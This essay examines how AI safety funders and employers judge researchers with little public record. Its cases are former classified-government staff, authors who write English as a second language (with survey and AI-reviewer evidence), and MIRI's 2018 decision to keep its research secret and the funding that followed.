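An outsider can learn very little from a JSCoRE paper. The NSA released the contents lists of the first three volumes after a freedom of information request, but blacked out many of the titles. The Federation of American Scientists noticed that one of the withheld titles, "The Darkness of Things", had already appeared in a public report by a government watchdog. The writer Wayne Biddle mocked the journal's claim to peer review, calling a secret journal "a kaffeeklatsch, not a scientific forum".

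Cleared reviewers can catch a mistake as well as anyone, and a paper that passes their review is better evidence of ability than one that nobody has checked. But the pool of reviewers is small, they may all work for the same few agencies, and outsiders don't know how many papers they reject. A funder therefore cannot tell whether a paper accepted by JSCoRE is more like a top conference paper or an internal memo.

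### Leaving for an employer without clearance

When a researcher moves within government, the new employer can usually assess their secret work by asking people with clearance about it. According to the entry *AI Security Institute* on Kris Yotam's wiki, Adam Beaumont was chief AI officer at GCHQ before he became interim director of AISI. The people who appointed him could in principle find out what he had done at GCHQ.

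An AI safety non-profit usually cannot have an applicant's classified work assessed. A company could agree to show an expert a researcher's old papers, but only cleared people with an official reason may see classified work. A retired officer who still has a clearance therefore cannot read an applicant's reports as a favour to a funder.

The rules also limit what applicants can offer in place of publications. The CIA tells former staff not to include countries, exact numbers, technical details or the names of units smaller than an office in their résumés. "Led a team of 14 that built a system for detecting AI-written malware" might become "led a team working on software". The agency asks them to submit no more than two résumés, LinkedIn updates or similar documents a year, though they can adapt an approved text to each job if they add nothing about the agency. They should also contact the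 review board before using CIA colleagues as references.

The time it takes to get a résumé approved also matters. AI specialists are used to starting work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The NSA usually takes up to six weeks to approve a résumé. It therefore makes sense for staff who plan to leave to get a general résumé approved before they start looking, but they may not know what a grantmaker wants to hear about until the grantmaker asks.

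British civil servants who worked on unclassified subjects can publish more easily. They remain bound by confidentiality after they leave, but the Code does not expressly require them to keep clearing every text that draws on their experience. The researcher who wanted to criticise the AI test could probably publish her post soon after leaving AISI, provided it revealed no confidential information.

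Taking a new job may cause her more problems than publishing a blog post. The Business Appointment Rules can restrict jobs outside government for two years after senior officials leave, and normally for one year after others do. The rules exist largely to prevent conflicts of interest, so a move from AISI to a company whose models AISI tests is an obvious case for scrutiny. A Civil Service Commission review published in November 2026 recommended modernising the rules for senior officials.

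Nobody appears to have followed people from classified work into AI safety to see how funders and employers assess them. A clearance is an advantage for jobs that involve secret information, since getting one can take months. For other jobs, it shows that a government trusted the person with secrets, not that she is a good researcher. Government experience counts for more in governance jobs, where MATS Research's interviewees found it scarce, so a former official may do well there even if she has published nothing. A former NSA scientist who wants money for independent technical research is in a much weaker position.

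AISI's hiring offers one way to assess a researcher whose work is secret. AISI introduced several technical and behavioural interviews so that it could hire specialists without open competition, and the Civil Service Commission made such interviews a condition of approval. The interviews test what candidates can do now, so someone who has spent ten years on secret work can pass them. However, AISI's 2026 advert for a Chief Research Officer lists "a significant body of research work in frontier AI" as an essential requirement. The advert does not require the work to be public, and a panel with the right clearances could consider secret research. A private funder with the same requirement would have to take such research on trust.

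## Researchers who write English as a second language

Second-language authors can publish without permission, but writing may take them more time and effort, and readers may mistake awkward sentences for weak research. Most of the evidence comes from academic publishing in other fields, with a few studies of machine learning papers. None of it measures decisions about AI safety grants or jobs.

### How much longer a page takes

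*The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science* (Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 908 environmental scientists of eight nationalities, conducted between June and October 2021. The native speakers were British and Nigerian. The rest came from countries with moderate average English proficiency (Spain, Bolivia, Ukraine) or low average proficiency (Japan, Bangladesh, Nepal). To avoid vague guesses, the survey asked how long people had spent on the last paper they read and the last one they wrote. The table compares researchers who had published only one paper in English.

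| | Native speakers | Moderate-English countries | Low-English countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time to read a paper | – | 47% | 91% |
| Extra time to write a first draft | – | 51% | 30% |
| Have had a paper rejected because of its English | 14% | 38% | 36% |
| Often or always have to improve the English when revising | 3% | 43% | 43% |

The reading figures may matter most. Amano and colleagues calculate that someone from a country with low English proficiency who reads 200 papers a year needs about 19 extra working days to read them. Second-language speakers also estimated that they would read and write faster in their own language than native speakers do in English, which suggests that English, not a difference in ability, slows them down. That comparison relies on imagined papers, so it is the weakest part of the survey.

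All the figures are self-reported, and an author who blames the English for a rejection may be wrong. But everybody in the sample had published in English at least once, so the survey missed the people who gave up. The gap in drafting time disappears among researchers with many papers. They may have improved with practice, but Amano and colleagues suspect that slower writers had left research.

A later survey, by contrast, found no clear gap in drafting time. Peters, Cimendereli and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Challenges Faced by Non-native English Speakers in Philosophy*, collected usable answers from 1,615 philosophers in late 2024. Second-language speakers reported taking 4.8 months to research and draft their latest English paper, against 5.2 for native speakers, a difference that could easily be chance. Peters and colleagues suggest that second-language authors stop polishing earlier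 and leave the rest to proofreaders or AI tools. AI tools were far better in 2024 than in 2021, but this doesn't prove that they closed the gap.

After adjusting for academic position and region, philosophers with English as a second language had published 35% fewer papers in English than native speakers, and even the most proficient had published 27% fewer. About 22% of second-language philosophers had had a paper rejected because of its English, compared with 7% of native speakers. The sample was self-selected, so people with a grievance about English may be over-represented.

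Researchers with few papers in English may also have published more in other languages. According to *Language, economic and gender disparities widen the scientific productivity gap*, early- and mid-career scientists who speak English as a second language had published more papers than native English speakers when papers in all languages were counted. An evaluator who searches only in English would miss some of that work and might not realize it. This is easier to fix than secrecy, because an evaluator who asks for the other papers can read them in machine translation.

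The surveys also give a rough estimate of the effort that publishing takes, which I earlier set at three times a native speaker's as an example. If writing takes only 50% more effort, the effort in that model rises from 0.1 to 0.15, and the share of researchers who stay silent rises from 20% to 30%. An evaluator who ignored the difference would rate the silent ones only slightly too low. But building a public record in AI safety involves more than drafting. Someone who posts on LessWrong has to read long comments and answer them while people are still interested, and reading slowly hurts her more there than writing slowly does in a journal.

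She may also meet fewer people. In Amano and colleagues' survey, about 30% of early-career Japanese and Spanish researchers often or always skipped English-language conferences because of the language, and about half avoided giving talks at them. Among the philosophers, 65% of second-language speakers had at some point avoided asking a question at an English event, compared with 16% of native speakers. AI safety organisations rely heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trust, so missing these conversations could hurt a researcher's chances more than not having written a few posts.

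### Whether readers mark down the research for its English

Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali (2020), in *Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing*, tested experimentally whether readers like the same research better in smoother prose, which a survey cannot show. They prepared a second version of each of four research abstracts, with the same content but in English that departed from academic norms. One sentence, for example, had "development of the tone in bilingual child" in place of "development of tone in bilingual children". Scholars then rated the scientific quality of the abstracts on a five-point scale, with no information about who wrote them.

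Abstracts in non-standard English got lower ratings (b = −1.34, p = .048). If the coefficient is in log odds, as is usual in this kind of model, their odds of a higher rating were about a quarter of those for abstracts in standard English. That would be a large penalty, but the margin of error ranges from a much larger penalty to almost none.

A mistake in the survey also meant that half the participants saw all four abstracts in standard English, so only two abstracts appeared in both versions. Of 102 people who responded, 37 rated all four. When Politzer-Ahles and colleagues analysed only those 37, the odds for the non-standard version were about 40% of those for standard English. When they compared only the two abstracts that appeared in both versions, the odds were about half. Neither result was statistically significant, and they call their findings inconclusive. They had also made the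 English worse than most second-language scholars write, and didn't check that readers understood it as well as the standard version.

Non-standard English clearly lowered the ratings of one of the two abstracts but not of the other. If it does hurt some texts more than others, an evaluator can't correct for the bias by adding a fixed number of points to every second-language author's score. With only two abstracts, though, the pattern may well not be real.

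Real reviews suggest the same thing but are harder to interpret. In *You Cannot Sound Like GPT*, Lepp and Smith (2025) analysed more than 76,000 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, between 2018 and 2024. They counted the sentences in which reviewers criticised or praised the writing, and found a significant bias against authors at institutions in countries where English is less widely spoken. ICLR hides authors' names from reviewers, although reviewers can sometimes guess them from a preprint.

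Some of those papers may have been harder to follow, which would make the criticism fair, but the reviews alone can't show whether they were. Lepp and Smith therefore also interviewed 14 conference participants. Some reviewers among them said they associated certain features of writing with certain language backgrounds, and those backgrounds with the quality of the science. In the philosophers' survey, one journal editor said they had met several referees who recommended rejection for stylistic reasons, and a second-language speaker admitted having to resist the impulse to take people less seriously when their English wasn't fluent.

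This seems to affect AI reviewers less. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 ICLR papers in two styles, one typical of native speakers and one typical of second-language authors. The second style had a narrower vocabulary and less varied sentences, but no grammatical errors. Six AI models reviewed both versions. Five gave the native-like version the higher score slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant for any model, and the average scores were nearly identical.

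The test could detect a bias. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues told three of the models to give substantial weight to linguistic style, all three clearly preferred the native-like versions, by ratios of 2.2 to 6.8.

How confident the paper sounded did matter. Another pair of rewrites kept the findings the same but varied the number of cautious phrases such as "appears" or "tends to", from fewer than 1 per 1,000 words in the confident version to nearly 14 in the cautious one. All six models preferred the confident version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted only the confident version for 21% of the papers, and only the cautious version for 3%. In a smaller test that varied both language style and confidence, most models preferred a confident paper in second-language style to a cautious one in native style.

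This could still affect second-language authors, because expressing the right degree of certainty is one of the harder things to learn in a foreign language. Someone who knows only a few ways to say "probably" may sound timid or reckless. If a funder used AI to sort applications, an applicant who states her uncertainty honestly, in any language, might do worse than one who doesn't.

The human and AI results don't necessarily conflict, because Politzer-Ahles and colleagues put grammatical errors into their abstracts, while Macharla Vasu and colleagues kept errors out. Perhaps people mark down mistakes but nobody much minds plain prose. If so, a good proofreader would remove most of the penalty. One philosopher put the price of professional help at up to €400 a paper, not counting revisions, while an AI tool does it for almost nothing.

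### Native speakers in influential posts

A community organiser from France who helped run effective altruism's Swiss branch raised a broader complaint at a 2023 conference and later on the EA Forum. She argued that people sound less convincing in a second language, so fewer non-native speakers reach positions of influence. In her view, the native speakers in those positions then choose projects and people they find easy to understand, so the pattern continues.

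Another member checked LinkedIn profiles to see who held the influential posts. The table shows the results from around that time, which may be out of date. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) supports local groups and runs conferences.

| Group | People counted | Second-language speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a 2023 forum for the movement's leaders | 31 | 7, with 2 more uncertain |
| Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team (then Open Philanthropy's) | 6 | 2 |
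| CEA's groups team | 6 | 3 |
| EA Funds' grant managers | 4 | 0 |
| EA Funds' grant advisers | 7 | 2 |

Someone else added that only 4 of CEA's roughly 40 staff spoke English as a second language, and that 3 of those 4 worked on the groups team.

Whether native speakers are over-represented depends on the comparison. They make up about 7% of the world's population, but there is little reason to expect the same share in a movement that began largely in Britain and the United States. For technical AI safety, machine learning researchers are a more sensible comparison. Lepp and Smith found that between 2022 and 2023, ICLR authors from countries whose students normally need an English test for a US university began to outnumber the rest. By that standard, second-language speakers look under-represented in the EA counts. But those counts include nobody chosen specifically to do technical AI safety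 research, and they don't show how many second-language speakers applied.

The most direct reply on the forum was that communicating in English is one of the most important skills for most professional jobs in effective altruism, and above all for thought leadership. The commenter argued that people who have practised it since childhood will naturally be over-represented. They called this unfair in a cosmic sense but compared it to the shortage of short people in basketball, which does not show that anything is wrong with basketball.

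Others answered that academia and technology start-ups also depend on English but seem to employ people with a much wider range of native languages. They gave no figures for this impression, though the mix of authors at ICLR supports it for machine learning. Another commenter wanted leaders to be good at logic, statistics and some area of science, and saw no need for pristine English if someone could easily translate what they wrote.

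I think the basketball comparison works for some jobs but not others. Someone who briefs ministers or speaks for an organisation has to persuade people in English, so an employer who tests for that is testing a skill the job requires. An engineer who looks for hidden goals inside a model mostly needs to run good experiments and explain them to colleagues who know the subject. A grantmaker who prefers another applicant because her proposal reads more smoothly is choosing by a skill that the engineer's work hardly uses.

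The organiser's example of a funding problem has little to do with language. Someone told her that a Swiss project was hard to assess because they didn't know how selective it was, while they had a much better sense of similar projects in the United States. Evaluators have the same difficulty interpreting a civil service grade or an award from an unfamiliar country. Better knowledge of foreign institutions would help, and second-language speakers on the funder's staff might well have that knowledge.

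### AI help and the value of polished prose

Second-language authors appear to gain more from AI writing tools than native speakers do. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. They used a statistical detector to find each author's first abstract with signs of AI help, then compared the author's output before and after that abstract with the output of similar authors whose abstracts showed no such signs.

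Output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% on SSRN (social sciences). Kusumegi and colleagues guessed authors' backgrounds from their names and institutions. Depending on the archive, output rose by 43% to 89% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, and by 24% to 46% for those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries.

These estimates of the tools' effect are probably too high. The detector can identify someone as an AI user only when they post a paper, so people will tend to enter that group during productive periods. Kusumegi and colleagues say they cannot establish cause. Names are also a poor guide to the language someone grew up speaking, and the main comparison leaves out core AI fields because those were growing so fast.

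AI tools may help with more than wording. In a randomised experiment, researchers sent authors AI-generated comments on more than 31,000 preprints. Those authors were about 13% more likely to revise their papers than authors who got no comments. The effects were strongest among authors from regions where English is not the dominant research language. A young researcher in Hanoi with nobody nearby to criticise a draft may value such comments more than corrected grammar.

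As good prose gets easier to produce, evaluators can learn less from it. Kusumegi and colleagues measured the complexity of each preprint's writing, by sentence length and syllables per word, and checked whether the preprint later appeared in a journal or conference. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI help, but a lower chance among papers with them. They found the same reversal in the scores that reviewers gave to 7,243 submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2024.

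Polished prose was never a very good signal of ability, and it always understated the ability of second-language authors, so in one way they lose little when evaluators can no longer learn much from the writing. But evaluators will then look for something else. Kusumegi and colleagues fear that editors and reviewers will rely more on an author's reputation and institution, as the noisy-signal model would predict. A second-language author at a famous laboratory would then benefit from both better prose and the laboratory's name. One at an unknown university might be judged by her affiliation alone, just when her writing has stopped holding her back.

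Readers can also hold an author's use of ChatGPT against them. ICLR reviewers' bias changed only slightly after ChatGPT appeared. Lepp and Smith's interviews suggest this is because reviewers now treat a ChatGPT style as a hint about where authors come from, much as they used to treat a missing plural "s". Authors know this and described continually removing features of their writing that might give them away.

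Researchers who write English as a second language have reason to expect suspicion. According to *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), Lin and Zhu found in 2025 that second-language authors use AI help significantly more than native speakers do, and the tools probably push their text towards American norms. A guest author worries in *From Language Barrier to AI Bias* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2025) that the tools also blur an author's own voice. That would be a particular loss on a forum, where people follow individual writers.

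### When forums reject AI-written text

A moderator of LessWrong, one of AI safety's forums, has defended disallowing AI-assisted writing there, even for second-language authors. The moderator accepts that these authors may have gained something from AI tools that native speakers did not, and finds it sad that they can't use them on the forum. But the moderator argues that AI-assisted text is often so unpleasant that readers abandon it and vote it down, whether the AI supplied the ideas or only the wording.

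The moderator thinks an exception for second-language authors would be impractical because someone would have to draw a line and judge each essay against it. Moderators already struggle with a huge increase in AI-assisted essays, most of them very poor, and expect to automate more of the screening. The moderator also sees little danger in the ban, since at worst it puts everyone back where they were before the tools existed.

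That last argument mostly holds for native speakers. A second-language author who gives up AI help returns to her old English, but her readers now look for signs of AI in everything. The ban also leaves human editors as the only help she may use. Amano and colleagues found that Japanese researchers tended to pay for professional editing, while researchers from poorer countries with low average English proficiency mostly went without any checking. A rule against free AI editing therefore hurts a researcher in Kathmandu more than one in Tokyo, and hurts a native speaker least.

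Enforcement may add to the difference. Kusumegi and colleagues admit that their detector almost certainly misses authors who edit AI text heavily. Someone with excellent English can ask an AI for a draft, notice which phrases sound artificial and replace them. An author who used AI only to translate her own ideas may not notice those phrases, so moderators are more likely to catch her, although she did more of the thinking.

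Detectors can also flag people who used no AI. Some look for predictable wording, and second-language authors tend to use a narrower vocabulary and fewer stock academic phrases. As an invented example, suppose that newcomers send a forum 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 700, native speakers wrote 240 and second-language authors wrote 60. A detector catches 90% of the AI essays, and wrongly flags 5% of the native speakers' essays and 20% of the second-language authors'. It then rejects 630 AI essays and 24 human ones, 12 from each group. More than 96% of the rejections are correct, so the moderators would have good reason to be satisfied with the detector, even though it was four times as likely to reject a second-language author's essay as a native speaker's. A forum could measure its own rates by running essays from before 2022 through its detector.

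A false rejection does most harm to a newcomer, because she has no earlier posts to show that this is how she writes, and a grantmaker would find no record of the rejection. Linking to a version in her own language may not show that the ideas are hers, since an AI could have written that too. Her answers to ten minutes of questions about the essay would be better evidence, and she could give them in writing if she finds spoken English stressful. A grantmaker with a shortlist of twenty has time for this, unlike a moderator with hundreds of submissions.

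## Whether secret research deserves less funding: the case of MIRI

A grantmaker who doubts that an applicant wrote her own essay can ask her about it. Deciding what to do is harder when an organisation stops publishing most of its research, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did in 2018. MIRI, a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. It spent years arguing in public that advanced AI could be dangerous, then turned mainly to mathematical research in 2013. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, became its largest funder. Both organisations explained many of their decisions online, so the case is unusually well documented.

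MIRI's example is most relevant to the last premise of the argument for silent researchers, that the value of publishing does not justify the difference in how evaluators treat them.

### Five results and a hundred hours

By 2016 MIRI had published a lot, but Open Philanthropy still found its work hard to judge. The research fell between academic fields, so few outsiders had the background to assess it. Open Philanthropy therefore looked closely at five results from the previous 18 months that MIRI considered especially noteworthy. It asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, partly to see what another new hire might add.

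Four of the five concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove. Someone who has not calculated the trillionth digit of pi can reasonably say there is a 10% chance that it is a 7, although the answer is already fixed. MIRI wanted a general theory of such judgements because a very capable AI would have to make them too.

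Three of the results were finished papers, and a fourth was an unpublished draft. Open Philanthropy sent each of these to two of its four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei). It also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The fifth result, logical induction, had no outside reviewer because MIRI had not written it up and wanted it kept confidential. MIRI presented it in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy programme officer, and both wrote reviews. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

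Most reviewers found MIRI's work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The main exception was a paper that its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy compared the overall output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers also doubted that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial for making AI safe.

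MIRI had told Open Philanthropy beforehand that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not the research had made progress. If that was right, the reviews were weak evidence against MIRI. But an organisation with nothing to offer could make the same prediction, and Open Philanthropy saw no better way to judge the research.

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but gave $500,000. It made the grant partly because it was unsure of its own verdict and wanted to support unusual approaches. It also credited MIRI with describing the problem of giving AI the right goals long before most people took it seriously. MIRI thought logical induction was more impressive than its older work, but Open Philanthropy remained substantially uncertain after the confidential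 presentation and wanted to review a written version.

### One enthusiastic reader

MIRI then published logical induction, and in 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, 2.5 times the previous annual rate. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by an unnamed machine learning researcher who cared about AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in the wider field. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

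One review would not normally have persuaded Open Philanthropy to make such a grant. Its advisers' opinions, taken together, still left it sceptical, but it now had a stronger case that MIRI's work might turn out to be extremely valuable. It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement.

A funder who keeps asking readers will eventually find one who loves even a mediocre result. If each of ten qualified readers had a 10% chance of loving it, there would be a 65% chance that at least one did. But Open Philanthropy was willing to back long shots, and for those, one excellent reader's enthusiasm may matter more than the average opinion. Publication made that reader much easier to find, since any expert could now look at the result.

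### The decision to stop publishing

At Thanksgiving 2018, MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would keep a result inside the institute unless they explicitly decided to release it, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. The policy covered a programme begun in 2017 that looked for new foundations for AI as an alternative to gradient descent, which trains today's models through small, repeated corrections. Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, explained the reasons for the policy.

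Soares worried that a deep insight into safe AI might also help people build more powerful AI. His example of a discovery that would be safe to publish was interval arithmetic, which calculates with an upper and a lower bound instead of a single number, so that users know how large the error can be. It makes computers more reliable but no faster. His example of a riskier one was probability theory, which cannot sort pictures of cats by itself but was central to the invention of machine learning. He thought it very hard to tell in advance which kind of insight MIRI would find, so he wanted to wait, perhaps for a very long time, before releasing anything.

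He also thought secrecy helped people think. Researchers who expected to publish tended to flinch from ideas whose dangers they had not yet considered. Researchers at MIRI's closed retreats reported that they could think more freely.

Finally, he saw little use in explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders. Michael Faraday recorded his understanding of electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of notes, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations, and most scientists were better off waiting for the equations. MIRI believed it had little time before someone built dangerously capable AI, and preferred to spend it on research.

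Only the worry about powerful AI concerns an information hazard. The other reasons are about productivity, and they would apply to many scientists who publish anyway. A funder can treat the productivity reasons differently because they rest on a prediction. Soares expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research significantly, and a donor could wait and see whether it did.

Soares expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit and judge researchers, get useful criticism, and raise money, because donors would not know whether the work deserved support. He thought MIRI could now accept these drawbacks, partly because money was less of a constraint than it had been. Much of that money had come from a funder won over by a published result.

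Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described MIRI as the first prominent AI research group to stop publishing all its findings. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the move was useful if only because it would provide data about the consequences.

### What happened to the money

MIRI began its yearly fundraiser a few days after the announcement. In five weeks it raised $951,817 from 348 donors, according to *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019). MIRI (2018) had set targets of $500,000 to cover the next year's ordinary spending and $1.2 million for faster growth. A year earlier it had raised $2.5 million, but cryptocurrency prices were much higher in 2017, and some of its largest supporters held cryptocurrency.

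MIRI's 2019 fundraiser brought in $601,120 against a goal of $1 million. *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* lists eight possible reasons for the shortfall, including tax changes, the chance absence of very large gifts, and MIRI's secrecy policy. Several donors had told MIRI that they disagreed with the policy, or that they could no longer compare MIRI with other organisations. MIRI did not know how much each reason mattered.

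Secrecy seems to explain little of the fall in donations between 2018 and 2019. About 37% of the 2018 total, or $352,000, came from matching schemes, in which a company or a wealthy donor adds to other people's gifts. The 2019 total included about $46,000 of matching from Facebook. Without these matching funds, donations were about $600,000 in 2018 and at most $555,000 in 2019. Donors' own gifts therefore fell by about 7%, or slightly more if employers also matched some of them, while the total fell by 37%. The comparison is rough because matching attracts gifts that donors might not otherwise make, and because the 2018 donors could already have heard about the new policy.

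In the summer of 2015, well before the policy, MIRI raised $631,957 from 263 donors (Soares, 2015). So the 2019 result was close to normal for MIRI's supporters, but the institute had grown. Its fundraiser covered 38% of its spending in 2015 and only about 10% in 2019. Most of the rest had to come from large funders, and Open Philanthropy's support was growing.

| Open Philanthropy grant | Amount | Main basis for the size |
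|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | Reviews of five results, one of them confidential |
| 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | A very positive review of logical induction |
| 2019 | $2.65 million over two years | Average of committee votes |
| 2020 | $7.70 million | Average of committee votes |

The committee consisted of Open Philanthropy staff and trusted outside advisers. Its members read material from several organisations, discussed the organisations, and each divided a fixed budget among them. Open Philanthropy then averaged their allocations. It admits in *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* that it was not vetting these organisations as thoroughly as it would like, and that individual donors sometimes thought its investigations were deeper than they were. A grant from a big funder therefore doesn't prove that somebody has checked the secret work.

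Open Philanthropy wrote in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* that it saw the advantages and drawbacks of supporting MIRI much as it had before. It gave the same explanation for the 2020 grant, and mentioned no new technical review in either case. Committee members may have learned about the secret programme in private conversations, but the published reasons are based on MIRI's earlier reputation.

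The larger grants show that a large funder kept supporting MIRI after it began keeping research secret. Secrecy may still have reduced MIRI's funding, since Open Philanthropy might have given even more if it could have read the work.

Meanwhile, MIRI's own reports were getting gloomier. In December 2019 Soares described "steady progress", though slower than he had expected, and said he hoped for more exciting results reasonably soon (MIRI (2019)). His example of progress was noticing that one branch of mathematics was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. An outsider could not have told from this account whether the programme was going well.

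A year later, the project was no longer MIRI's main effort. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that it had "largely failed". Neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. Soares did not know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. MIRI had received about $6.4 million so far in 2020, roughly two-thirds of it from Open Philanthropy.

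The admission does not prove that the secrecy was a mistake, because ambitious public research fails too. But the promised speed-up was not enough, and Soares gave slow progress as part of the reason for stopping.

### Larks's objection and two replies

A pseudonymous writer, Larks, used to review AI safety organisations every year to help donors choose between them. He compared what each group had produced with what it had spent. MIRI spent about $6 million in 2019 and kept most of its research private, so this comparison no longer worked well for MIRI.

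Larks thought that some safety research might have to be secret, and he did not want researchers to reveal dangerous ideas to please donors. But he would not give money to people just because they said they were doing good things. Researchers may also stay silent because they have failed to produce anything publishable, because they enjoy believing that they have exciting secrets, or because they are doing something bad and hoping nobody notices. He thought MIRI's staff were obviously intelligent, but this reassured him only a little, because talented groups have spent years in isolation on pointless work. He also worried that hiding the best research would make the whole field look unproductive to newcomers.

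He had already considered possible solutions in his 2018 review. Donors could support people whose honesty they trusted completely, but he did not think MIRI or many other organisations met that standard. Alternatively, major donors could read the secret work and vouch for it to smaller ones. He was not aware of MIRI doing this.

Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, answered that outsiders had hardly checked MIRI's work when it was public. Most academics and companies had no interest in it. A few people, including Christiano and Wei Dai, had engaged with it, but mostly said they did not see why it would succeed. Pace had spent years failing to understand MIRI's published mathematics, until two of its researchers explained it better. He therefore did not think he had lost much by not seeing the new work.

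Someone else pointed out that Open Philanthropy had checked MIRI's research and given it a substantial grant because of logical induction, and Pace agreed. The exchange shows that Pace was right about ordinary readers, but that outside checking still mattered a great deal, because one careful reader of one public result helped bring in millions of dollars. Pace wanted MIRI to write up a few clear results over the following years for reasons like this. He also thought its secrecy hurt recruitment and public debate.

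Pace and Larks disagreed about how much to trust MIRI's reports on itself. Larks gave them little weight, because organisations differ in how optimistically they describe their work. Pace found an admission of slow progress somewhat reassuring, since a dishonest group would have claimed that all was well. Soares's frank announcement of failure in 2020 supports Pace's view that MIRI was honest. But the reports were still an unreliable guide for donors, who read one December that results should come reasonably soon and the next that the project had largely failed.

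Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician whose research MIRI funded, gave a different reply. She published nearly all her own work and thought it fair to judge an organisation only by what it makes public. But she saw no reason to disqualify an organisation for also working in private, just as donors do not reject a charity for having some administrative costs if it does enough good in spite of them.

To apply Kosoy's rule, suppose that an open organisation spends $2 million a year, and that a partly secret one spends $6 million and publishes work of the same value. A donor who counts the hidden work as worthless would find the partly secret organisation three times as expensive. To be as good a buy, its hidden work would have to be worth twice its public work. If the donor thinks the hidden work has only a one-in-four chance of being worth anything, it would have to be worth eight times the public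 work when it succeeds. A donor may well believe that of a group with a brilliant record. The rule fails if the hidden work does harm, the most serious of Larks's possibilities.

MIRI's public work was unrepresentative of the rest, as MIRI itself said. Donors who liked its 2020 papers on the nature of agents could not infer anything from them about its secret software experiments. The public work that year was going better than the programme MIRI had been most excited about.

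### Does public research deserve a premium?

Larks's objection is about trust, and a trusted expert who read the work could answer much of it. A stronger case for paying less for secret research would hold even if donors knew how good it was. It goes like this:

1. Outsiders can check public research.
2. Other researchers can build on it.
3. Funders who reward these benefits will get more useful research.

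Publication lets outsiders check research, but they often don't. Open Philanthropy had to recruit reviewers for MIRI's finished papers, and it had trouble finding a suitable reviewer for the most technical of them. A confidential result that two experts have studied is better checked than a public preprint that nobody has read. Funders should therefore give credit for checking, whether it happened in public or in private. Publication still has an advantage over private review, because a critic whom nobody thought to invite may find the mistake.

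The claim that others can't build on secret research is stronger. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and several colleagues, including a MIRI researcher, published a paper on AI systems that develop goals of their own during training. MIRI reported that it had led to new conversations and research across the field. Researchers outside MIRI can't build on the secret programme in the same way, or learn from its failure. Soares was unsure why it had failed, and outside researchers might have been able to tell him. They might also be repeating the same mistake without knowing it.

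How much publishing helps depends on who would use the work. Soares observed that machine learning researchers made no practical use of logical induction, and he did not expect them to. Publishing his early notes might have helped almost nobody, whereas publishing a good test for dangerous behaviour could help every AI company.

In an invented example, a result is worth 10 units to the group that finds it and 3 units to each of five other groups that would use it. It is worth 25 units in total if the group publishes it and 10 if nobody else sees it. A funder could sensibly pay 2.5 times as much for the published result. If no other group would use it, the funder would have no reason to pay more.

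Now suppose that publication also carries a 5% chance of a misuse that does 400 units of harm. The expected harm is 20, so the published result is worth 5 units, half as much as the secret one. Sharing the result privately with two of the other groups adds 6 units to its value. If that carries a 1% chance of the same misuse, the expected harm is 4 and the result is worth 12. Sharing with a few trusted groups is better here than either publishing or total secrecy. Soares wanted to keep this option open, and imagined MIRI deciding for each finding whether to tell the general public or only other careful research groups.

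The claim about incentives is the weakest, because the funder usually cannot see the hazard. In the example, the funder would pay for 25 units and get 5. The researcher may know about the danger, but she also knows she will earn more if she publishes. Larks wrote in 2018 that refusing to fund secret work encourages people to reveal dangerous information for money. People who are unsure whether a result is dangerous will feel this pressure most, since they can easily persuade themselves that it is safe.

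A premium also affects what people choose to study. Suppose that one project is certain to produce a paper worth 5 units, while another has a 20% chance of producing a result worth 50, which the researcher could safely show only to AI companies. The second project is worth 10 units on average, but a funder who counts papers will reward the first. Something similar happens among public projects. Soares complained that no AI venue welcomed papers whose main message was that the authors had become less confused about something. Such a result tends to sound obvious once stated, so it makes a poor credential even when it took years to reach.

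Abolishing the premium for public work would bring back Larks's first worry, because researchers with weak results would have an incentive to call them dangerous and keep them secret. A funder can reduce both problems by paying extra for public work only when it is clearly safe and other people would use it, and by expecting someone competent to review the rest.

This reasoning applies to projects, not to researchers. A funder who gives less to a secret project because fewer people will benefit from it has not misjudged the researcher. She shows legibility bias only if she also concludes that the researcher is less able, or if she holds the secrecy against the researcher when deciding on a later project that would be entirely public.

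### From one institute to an unknown applicant

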